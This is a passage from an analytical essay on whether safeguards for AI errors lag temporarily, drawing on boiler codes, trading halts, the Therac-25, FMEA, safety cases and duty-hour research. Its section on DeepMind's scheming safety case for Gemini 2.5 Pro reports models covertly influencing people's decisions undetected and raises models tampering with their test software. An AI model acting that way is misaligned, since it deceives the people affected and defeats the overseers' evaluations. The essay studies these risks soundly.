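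The steam boiler and the automated trading system offer a fair earlier test of whether the gap is temporary. Neither machine gets tired or forgets a step, and both failed in ways their operators didn't at first understand.

### Steam boilers

American steamboat boilers were exploding regularly by the 1820s, and engineers disagreed about why. One theory was that water touching red-hot iron broke down into explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the US Treasury, tested the theories by heating small boilers and deliberately bursting some. It found no support for the hydrogen theory and blamed more ordinary causes, such as excess pressure and poor materials.

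Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati. The law required inspections but didn't tell inspectors what to look for, and boilers kept exploding. A second law, in 1852, added yearly pressure tests and licences for engineers. The worst disaster still came in April 1865, when the boilers of the Sultana, one of which a mechanic had hastily patched, exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died.

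These laws covered steamboats, but most states had no such rules for factory boilers. On 20 March 1905, a boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the roof, and the building collapsed and burned. Fifty-eight people died. Engineers blamed a crack in a lap seam, a joint where the edges of the plates overlap. A boiler with a lap seam isn't quite round, so the plate bends slightly whenever the pressure changes. The bending can start a crack between the overlapping plates, where an inspector can't see it.

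Massachusetts wrote construction rules in 1907. Other states wrote different ones, which was awkward for manufacturers who sold across state lines, and in 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to draft a common code. The society adopted it early in 1915, as a single book of 114 pages. Its central formula sets the highest pressure at which a boiler may work:

working pressure = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × F)

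S is the strength of the plate, t is its thickness, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, and R is the inside radius of the shell. F is the factor of safety, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. By this calculation, a boiler with a half-inch plate, a plate strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam 80% as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. Dividing by 5 gives a maximum working pressure of about 147. The code also banned lap seams along the length of any shell more than 36 inches across.

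Both rules concern ways that metal fails. The formula includes E because seams are weaker than plates, and the ban removed a kind of crack that no boiler attendant could find by looking, however well rested or trained. But the code bound nobody until states wrote it into law and inspectors enforced it, which is a large part of why it came about 77 years after the first steamboat law.

### Automated trading

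Financial regulators moved much faster. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulator of futures markets later traced the fall to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster as the market fell.

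A five-second automatic pause stopped the fall in the futures market, but the disorder in individual shares continued. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before, some at a penny or less. Exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the overall fall never reached the 10% that would have triggered a halt.

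On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trading pause for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every US exchange. The regulators didn't publish their report on the causes until the end of September, and in 2015 prosecutors said a London trader's fake orders had also contributed to the crash.

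The rule could come before the explanation because it didn't depend on one. Trading programs can react to one another faster than people can check whether a price makes sense. A pause gives people time to check, whether the trouble began with a large sale, a software fault or a fraud. This supports the view that the gap is temporary, since it suggests that people can build some safeguards for AI before they have a theory of AI error.

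The first version was crude. Within a week it had halted trading in Washington Post Company stock because of a few mistaken trades. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with price bands. These block trades too far from a stock's recent average price (more than 5% away for most large stocks) and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, and the exchanges had to adjust the rule again.

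The other famous trading failure is less encouraging, because a relevant rule was already in force. Since July 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange, and to block any that looked mistaken or would exceed preset financial limits. On 1 August 2012 the systems of Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, failed in several steps:

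- A technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software started an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
- The old program no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.
- Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven good servers, which started the old program on those as well.

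In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the market access rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. Its computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

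In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, short for "systems compliance and integrity". It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues to test their systems, plan for breakdowns and report serious incidents. It addresses faulty software changes that spread before anyone understands them, such as the one that ruined Knight, but it does not cover ordinary brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

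### Machine evidence in American courts

Several counterparts for AI are now at the drafting stage, including one for the courts. Human witnesses testify under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination, which helps expose lies, poor memory and mistaken perception. "Machine Testimony", a 2017 Yale Law Journal article by Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these safeguards do little to expose machine errors. A program that matches DNA samples cannot take an oath or be cross-examined, but a design choice, a wrong input or a software fault can make it produce a false result, which a jury may rely on as it would on a witness's testimony. Roth proposed safeguards for machines, such as standards for their design and operation, and access before trial so that the other side can test them.

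The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would be a first step toward closing the gap. Under the existing Rule 702, a judge must check that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. If a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to the program's output. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, and took public comments until February 2026.

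The committee then revised the draft. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side notice. An explanatory note suggests questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the population involved in the case?
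- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- Can independent evaluators get access to it?
- Does it keep records that would let someone audit the result?

These are sensible questions about how machines go wrong, but they don't replace cross-examination. A validation study measures how often a system errs in general, whereas cross-examination helps to catch an error in a particular case. Furman acknowledges that losing it is a concern. The other side could offer data, its own expert or inconsistent earlier results, and the judge could warn the jury that machine evidence can be wrong. Nobody yet knows how many errors these substitutes would catch.

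The rule may never take effect. Some commentators told the committee there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's answer to critics who feared the rule would let in more of this evidence: "the status quo already allows this".

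On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the revised draft out for the new round of comment it would need. It wanted technical experts to examine the text in the autumn and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from the lawyers' advocacy group LCJ, mentions a symposium scheduled for that purpose in October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee had already studied AI evidence for three years, so even a successful rule would take more than six. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

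The same committee is trying a different approach to deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that pass for real ones). Only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the issue, so the committee sees no need for a rule now. But it is preparing one to keep in reserve, because technology develops quickly and rule-making is slow. If this works, the rule will be ready before an accident happens, unlike the rules for boilers and trading, which came afterward.

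### Approval rules for AI-assisted code

A company can quickly write a rule for its own staff. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. New uses of generative AI were among the contributing factors, and safeguards for them were "not yet fully established", according to an internal note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting. Under the reported remedy, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, *Proceed with caution*, 2026).

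That would be a typical first rule, written within days of the accident. But Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports this denial alongside leaked documents. In one, a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. In another, someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting to discuss it. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary measures. So Amazon seems to have slowed some changes down for a while, but outsiders can't be sure it ever required senior approval for AI-assisted code in particular.

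Amazon does confirm a broader rule, which makes peer review mandatory before engineers get access to live systems. It introduced the rule after a separate interruption at its cloud business, AWS, which it blames on misconfigured access controls. Amazon says this can happen with any developer tool, AI-powered or not.

If Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident on its shopping site is accurate, requiring approval of AI-written code might have been the wrong rule anyway. An AI tool gave an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, the engineer followed it, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A reviewer looking for faulty AI code would have found none. A limit on how far any single change can spread would have reduced the damage wherever the mistake came from, as a trading pause does.

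Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, objects to approval rules more generally, arguing in Military Times that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions soon stop paying attention. Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, which often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. A senior engineer who reads code closely does far more than press a key, but the difference shrinks as AI tools produce more code for the same number of senior engineers to read.

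By October 2026 Amazon had decided not to define good AI practice in its guideline for software engineers. A memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that any such definition would "likely look antiquated by this time next year", so the company would focus on outcomes. This is reasonable for a job description, but it is also a reason to doubt that a first rule will always follow an accident, because in this case the people best placed to write down good practice expect it to go out of date too quickly.

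### The fifty older mechanisms

Rosenbacke and colleagues coded their fifty older checks on power and error, and report that almost every one "began as one rule at one point", adopted by one party without waiting for the rest. If so, the first safeguards for AI need only one party willing to start.

The coding doesn't establish this, because it records which questions about control each mechanism helps to answer, such as who can say no, and not how the mechanism began. Some entries don't fit the claim. The missile inspections of 1987 needed two superpowers to sign a treaty, Ulysses at the mast is a story, and the Boeing 737 MAX is on the list because a safeguard failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues ranked the entries by familiarity and fairly call them "purely illustrative", but a list of famous safeguards can't show how often a necessary one never appeared.

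Some machines never got a safeguard that worked. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes, and American states eventually banned them. After the Hindenburg burned in 1937, operators gave up on hydrogen airships for passengers. The gap closed in these cases too, but only because people stopped using the machines. A survey of only the technologies still in use would find that nearly all acquired safeguards, partly because the others disappeared.

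### From "temporary" to "no extra caution"

Even if every gap eventually closes, people still have to decide what to do while it is open, and the precedents mostly favour caution. Two of the fifty mechanisms are temporary restrictions. Ships in quarantine waited forty days outside the harbour because checking them took longer than the voyage. In the 1970s, the scientists behind the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering paused some experiments, wrote safety rules and then resumed.

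The safety factor in ASME's boiler code is an example of temporary caution. It was set at five to allow for weaknesses that engineers couldn't yet measure. As steel, welding and inspection improved, ASME lowered it to four around the middle of the twentieth century and to 3.5 in 1999. Boilers stayed in use throughout, but at lower pressures than if everyone had assumed that engineers would soon learn what they didn't yet know.

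How much caution a temporary gap justifies depends on how long it lasts and on what closes it. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a year, and the oncologist leaves 5 errors uncaught per 1,000 cases. The machine leaves 8 until somebody builds a suitable safeguard, and 1 afterwards. Using the machine for every case then adds 30 errors a year during the gap and prevents 40 a year afterwards. A five-week gap, like the one before the trading pause, would add about 3 errors, which is negligible, while a six-year gap would add 180.

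Over twenty years with a six-year gap, the hospital has three main options:

| Use of the machine during the gap | Extra errors during the gap | Errors saved in the next 14 years | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 180 | 560 | 380 |
| One case in twenty | 9 | 560 | 551 |
| None | 0 | 560 | 560 |

The table assumes that the safeguard arrives after six years whatever the hospital does, and a defender of the temporary view should challenge this assumption. If harms come to light only through use, as in Gans's model, and every hospital chose the bottom row, the safeguard might never come and the saving would be zero. Limited use avoids this but may slow learning. With these invented figures, using the machine for one case in twenty is still better than using it for every case, unless limited use delays the safeguard by more than about four years. Someone who argues that no extra caution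 is needed because the gap is temporary would therefore have to show either that the gap will be very short or that only full use can close it.

Someone also has to build the safeguards. Boiler insurers lost money when boilers exploded, so they paid for inspectors. The SEC had authority over every exchange and detailed records of every trade. The evidence committee has authority too, but its procedure takes years. Amazon can act within days, but its rules bind only Amazon. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may have neither the records to see a pattern in the system's errors nor the power to make the developer fix them.

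### What would mark the gap as closed

A safeguard is better judged by whether it works on the machine's actual errors, for a particular task and with ordinary staff, than by whether a rule exists. Steamboats were already being inspected when the Sultana blew up, and Knight was already subject to the market access rule when it lost $460 million.

A hospital could estimate how many of the machine's errors its staff catch by planting known errors among the machine's reports. Airports already do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their screeners see. If staff caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be about 90%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including the rare and dangerous ones, and someone other than the vendor should choose them. The hospital would also have to repeat the test when the model version changed.

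The gap would close for that task once the machine's uncaught errors did no more harm than those of the people it replaced, and somebody had the authority to withdraw it if this stopped being true. That could happen for reading mammograms long before it happens for emergency triage. Until the gap closes, the hospital in the table has good reason to stay at one case in twenty.

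## The case that machine safeguards already exist

Many safety engineers would dispute the first two views' assumption that machines lack safeguards. Engineers have long worked with machines that fail in ways no person would. They have methods for finding such failures in advance and for limiting the damage from those they miss. On this view, a hospital worried about AI errors should start with what aircraft makers and nuclear plants already do.

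Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.) They reject the assumption that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" whose safety methods must be invented from scratch. They argue that somebody usually knew of the danger before a disaster, even though disasters often look like freak accidents. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, and managers launched anyway.

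According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations don't use what they know. They underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush the work and discourage bad news. They also assume that a system made of safe parts is safe, and they blame the operator when it fails. One American healthcare model, for example, judged how ill patients were by how much their care had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it, a mistake that someone using a spreadsheet could also have made.

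In this account, safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines. If a chatbot recommends a drug that a patient must not take, the hospital may blame the nurse who failed to notice. Kroll and colleagues would ask why the nurse was the only safeguard, and whether anyone had given the nurse enough time and information to catch the error.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

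Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to anticipate failures. A team divides a machine or process into parts, asks how each part could fail, and works out what would follow. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* traces the method to a 1949 US military manual. NASA used it for the Apollo programme, carmakers adopted it after Ford's troubles with the Pinto, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs later adapted it for hospitals.

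In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to catch, then multiplies the three scores. The scores correspond roughly to s, e and 1 − c in the earlier formula for harm, so engineers were allowing for uncaught errors long before hospitals bought AI.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. Part of the team's table might look like this, with invented scores:

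| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of catching | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out that the ward stopped a blood thinner | The tool never received the note | Patient keeps taking it and bleeds | 9 × 5 × 8 = 360 | Copy the medicines list directly from the prescribing system |
| Invents a follow-up appointment | The model fills a gap with a typical phrase | Nobody arranges one | 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 | Flag any sentence without a source in the record |
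| Repeats a diagnosis that doctors have ruled out | Old and new notes conflict | Patient gets the wrong treatment | 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 | Show the doctor both notes |
| Lists one medicine twice | The record holds duplicate orders | Patient takes a double dose | 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 | Check automatically for duplicates |
| Includes another patient's results | Someone attached the wrong file | Patient gets dangerous treatment | 10 × 1 × 5 = 50 | Block the draft unless the patient numbers match |

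The team starts with the highest score. Copying the medicines list without sending it through the model might reduce the frequency of the first failure from 5 to 1 and its score from 360 to 72. The multiplication is crude, however, because the mix-up between patients gets the lowest score in the table even though it could kill someone. The hospital version in the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* replaces the multiplication with a decision tree and a hazard score that the team reads from a table.

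Research can supply some of the entries. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) recommends testing such tools on missing data, conflicting observations, duplicate medication orders and outdated documents before any clinical use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. At those rates, four 40-sentence notes would contain about one serious invention between them. The study covered 18 experimental set-ups, so a particular hospital's tool could do much better or worse.

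Safeguards designed for these errors are also appearing. *CARE* (2026) describes a program that checks a finished medical summary for invented content and omissions, and flags individual sentences for a doctor to review. Its developers set the flagging threshold by testing it on labelled examples, to control the risk of missing an error, and they can recalibrate it for a different summarising model. This is close to the safeguard that is missing, according to the first view, although a flag helps only if the doctor then reads the record.

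### Fail-safe design and the Therac-25

Unlike an FMEA, fail-safe design also helps with failures that a team can't foresee. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a design that "fails in a safe way or degrades gracefully" when a fault occurs. One common form is the interlock, which prevents a dangerous action until some condition is met. For instance, a microwave oven won't run with its door open.

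The Therac-25, the radiation machine whose operators got used to pressing P to proceed, shows the danger of removing interlocks. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that could keep the beam off. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for much of this protection.

Patients began reporting burns in June 1985, and AECL told hospitals that its machine could not have caused them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers suspected a faulty switch. They couldn't reproduce the fault, but they modified the machine and announced that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the hospital staff trusted this figure and looked for other causes, including her heating pad, which they X-rayed.

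The explanation came from a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and reported that it had delivered too little radiation, so she pressed P. But the patient had received roughly 100 times his prescribed dose, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another man, who also died.

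This time the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the two kept trying until the message came back. Whether it appeared depended on how quickly she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished her correction within that time, one part of the software registered it and another didn't. The machine then moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL could reproduce the fault only after Hager explained how fast to type.

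Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same bug in the older Therac-20, where it had only been blowing fuses, mostly when a new class of students arrived and made unusual typing mistakes. The independent circuits had kept the beam off even though nobody knew the bug existed. This is probably the best evidence for the third view, because the same software error that killed people in one machine was only a nuisance in the other.

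In January 1987 a different software error gave another Yakima patient an overdose. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the agency could not possibly find "all potential failure modes and conditions of the software". Leveson and Turner report that the FDA therefore insisted on hardware protection as well as software fixes. One new circuit would shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever had caused it.

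AECL also carried out a failure modes and effects analysis of the machine. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a note that accompanies the 1993 article, the company treated any combination of software faults as a single event, without trying to work out how or why the software might fail. It also assumed that the software could not limit the damage from a failure it had started. An outside consultant read the code but couldn't establish high confidence in two complicated functions, so AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

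It took six overdoses and about two years to get an approved plan for repairing the Therac-25. It also took a persistent physicist, a regulator that could declare the machine defective, and a group of hospitals that met to compare experiences and press AECL for changes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is now widely used in radiation oncology, though it is slow and depends heavily on experts' experience, according to *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026). People had learned how to prevent such accidents, but *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review of the thirty years since, found that engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware backups with software.

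### Replay, rollback and faults that every copy shares

Hager could solve the problem because the machine did the same thing whenever he pressed the same keys fast enough. People who think the gap is temporary point to this ability to replay a failure, along with full logs and corrections that reach every copy. A hospital can also return to the previous version of a model if a new one turns out badly.

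All of these safeguards take preparation. The Therac-25's users asked for a printed record of what the machine had done, and AECL replied that there wasn't enough memory. To replay a discharge summary, a hospital must have kept the exact model version, its instructions and the patient's record from that day. Even then, the replay may produce a correct letter instead of repeating the error, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rollback can't recall letters that the hospital has already sent, and at Knight Capital it spread the fault to seven more servers. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace completely than many other engineered products, but its developers seldom keep good records of why they changed what it was meant to do.

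Any system that sends corrections to every copy of a piece of software can also spread faults. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets.

Suppose twenty hospitals each produce 50 discharge summaries a day with the same model, and a fault spoils one summary in 1,000. Together they send out about 30 bad summaries a month. Each hospital sees only one or two, which its staff may take for bad luck, but anyone who saw all 30 would soon suspect a pattern. The shared fault does twenty times as much damage as it would in one hospital, but it also produces twenty times as much evidence, which helps the hospitals only if somebody collects it.

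They could also try each new version at one hospital for a week before the others adopt it. A fault that spoils one letter in 20 would then show up in about 17 of 350 letters, but a trial this short would probably miss a rare fault.

### Safety cases

A hospital that has done all this still has to decide whether the tool is safe enough to use. In several industries, the people responsible for a system have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Then they or outside reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

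The main claim for the discharge tool might be that letters it drafts and a doctor signs contain no more harmful errors than letters doctors write alone. The evidence could include the FMEA table and a trial with planted errors. A reviewer might object that the doctors in the trial had more time than they would on a Friday evening. The hospital would have to answer the objection, limit the claim to wards with enough staff, or give up the claim.

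In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. According to DeepMind, the model would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and it would also have to understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that it could do neither well enough.

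Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. They conclude in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) that the published argument is too weak for a high-stakes decision. Two of their criticisms apply to AI safeguards in general.

DeepMind compared AI systems to human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill to do such harm. The reviewers reply that people have done enormous damage without hiding anything, as in Knight Capital's trading failure and the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers. They add that AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone has time to review, and may all fail in the same way because they are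 copies of one model. In some of DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. A company therefore can't assume that oversight designed for its staff will work equally well on its models.

The second criticism is that product testing alone is not enough. A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers keep changing their models. The test software may be faulty, or a model with access to it might tamper with it. No test of a model can show whether the company will keep its monitoring in place under commercial pressure, or whether the people in charge of safety are competent. The reviewers point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about the organisation as well as the product.

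Bloomfield helped develop the method the reviewers used, so it is not surprising that they found the case fell short of that method's standards. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed the model or had published it only as research, and DeepMind had itself acknowledged several of the weaknesses. The review supports the third view in one respect, since an established engineering method exposed serious gaps after about four months of one person's work. But it also shows that having such a method is not the same as having a safeguard, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

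### Errors that nobody listed

The main objection to the third view is that its tools need information nobody has about a learned model. In an FMEA, engineers go through parts that each have a known job, and they test a conventional program against a specification, a document that states what the program should do. Developers train a language model on examples, and no document states what it should write for every possible patient record. A team also can't go through the model's billions of internal numbers one at a time and work out what happens if each fails. The table for the discharge tool contains only failures that somebody thought of, and probably nobody would think of a strange error in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's sense.

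Kroll and colleagues partly concede this. They list as an open question whether safety methods need to change for systems "specified inductively rather than procedurally", meaning systems that learn from examples instead of following written steps.

One reply is to list the ways the output could be wrong, which doesn't require understanding the model. A letter can leave something out, add something false, or attach a true statement to the wrong patient or date. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer general questions for this purpose in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*: whether the answer varies when the same input is repeated, whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the answer, and whether performance declines gradually on unfamiliar cases.

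They apply their questions to an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations are hard to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore them all, or may follow them anyway. A list like this can cover the kinds of error fairly well, but a hospital can't learn from it how often each kind will occur or which patients it will affect.

Systems safety, the approach Kroll and colleagues favour, gives a more ambitious answer by starting from the harm. In Leveson's version, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), engineers first define the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They use the diagram to look for ways the system could reach a hazard, then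 add a control or, preferably, redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise.

For the discharge tool, one loss is a patient harmed by the wrong medicine. The hazard is a letter whose medicines list differs from the hospital's final orders. If the list comes directly from the prescribing system and the model can't edit it, the model can't corrupt it, however strange the model's errors are, and nobody needs a theory of why those errors happen. The Therac-25's new circuit worked the same way, measuring the radiation regardless of its cause. The model's job can therefore supply part of the specification that the model lacks.

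This works best when a dangerous result is easy to define and measure. A radiation dose can be compared with a limit, and a medicines list with the doctors' orders. But the letter containing that list also has to explain why the doctors changed a treatment and what the family doctor should watch for, and no sensor can detect a misleading explanation. The hospital could have doctors write that part, or rely on a reader to catch errors, which again raises the question of how many the reader will catch. A general-purpose model that staff use for hundreds of different tasks is even harder to safeguard, because someone would have to define the hazards of each task.

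The third view is therefore right about some tasks and parts of tasks, and there a hospital can reasonably be less cautious than the first view recommends, but it still has to install the safeguards and keep them working. Leveson's favourite example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the Thresher sank in 1963. It accepts only verifiable evidence and rules out estimates of how likely a future failure is. Before the programme, the navy lost a submarine about every three years on average. Leveson wrote in 2017 that it had lost no SUBSAFE submarines since. Kroll and colleagues count one loss, the Scorpion, but say the navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

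They also cite a precedent from software. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an error budget, an agreed amount of downtime. If a service uses up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. A hospital could agree on a number of harmful errors in discharge summaries and stop extending the tool to new wards once it reached that number. Counting these errors would be harder than measuring downtime. A website's engineers know within minutes that it is down, but a hospital may never hear that a letter left out the fact that a blood thinner had been stopped, so it would have to check a regular sample of letters against the patients' records.

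## Do the human safeguards work?

The case for caution depends partly on colleagues catching people's errors, but the 80% catch rate in the oncologist example was invented. Hospitals have used duty-hour limits, checklists and second readers long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The evidence for second readers is fairly good. The evidence for duty-hour limits and checklists is weaker than most people would expect, even though tired doctors do make mistakes and surgical teams do forget steps.

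### Shorter shifts with an extra doctor

The best evidence for duty-hour limits comes from two intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, normally worked every third night there and were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 at a stretch. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared this schedule with one of 60 to 63 hours a week and about 16 at a stretch. Each intern worked three weeks on each schedule. Doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors then rated each suspected error without knowing which schedule the intern had been on.

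Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, with its long shifts, than on the new one, at 136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days. A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day. The difference was largest for diagnostic errors, at 18.6 versus 3.3.

A serious error in this trial was one that harmed a patient or easily could have, and most did no harm. Osborne and Parshuram (2014), in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, point out that the units had almost identical rates of harmful errors on the two schedules, at 38.5 and 38.6 per 1,000 patient-days. But the trial was too small to show that long shifts are harmless. It had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in harmful errors involving interns.

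The trial also measured how many errors staff caught, which is rare. On the traditional schedule, staff intercepted 70.3 of the 136.0 serious errors (52%) before they reached the patient, and on the new one, 55.0 of the 100.1 (55%). About half of the interns' serious errors therefore got past the bedside nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors in intensive care. The true catch rates may be lower, because observers generally learned of errors that had reached patients when staff discussed them, and would have missed some that nobody noticed.

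A larger survey seemed to confirm the danger of long shifts. For *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns across the United States. Interns reported at least one significant error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months without any shift of 24 hours or more, in 9.8% of months with one to four such shifts, and in 16% of months with five or more. When they compared months worked by the same intern, the odds of reporting such an error were 7.5 times as high in months with five or more long shifts as in months with none.

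The weak point is that the interns judged for themselves whether fatigue had caused them to make a significant error, and someone who has been up all night is likely to blame fatigue. Errors that the interns attributed to other causes rose much less, with odds 1.4 times as high in the months with five or more long shifts. Interns also worked about 79 hours a week in those months, against 55 in months with none, and spending 43% more time at work gave them more opportunities to make mistakes. Osborne and Parshuram complain that research on duty hours has mostly ignored this.

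They also question how much limiting hours reduces fatigue. In the Boston trial, interns gained only about 20 minutes of sleep for each hour cut from their work. A cap on shifts won't help a doctor who sleeps badly because of a new baby or a body clock upset by night work.

### Two national trials of the rules

The Boston trial tested one carefully designed schedule. Two later trials tested what happens when a regulator changes the rules and leaves hospitals to work out the details.

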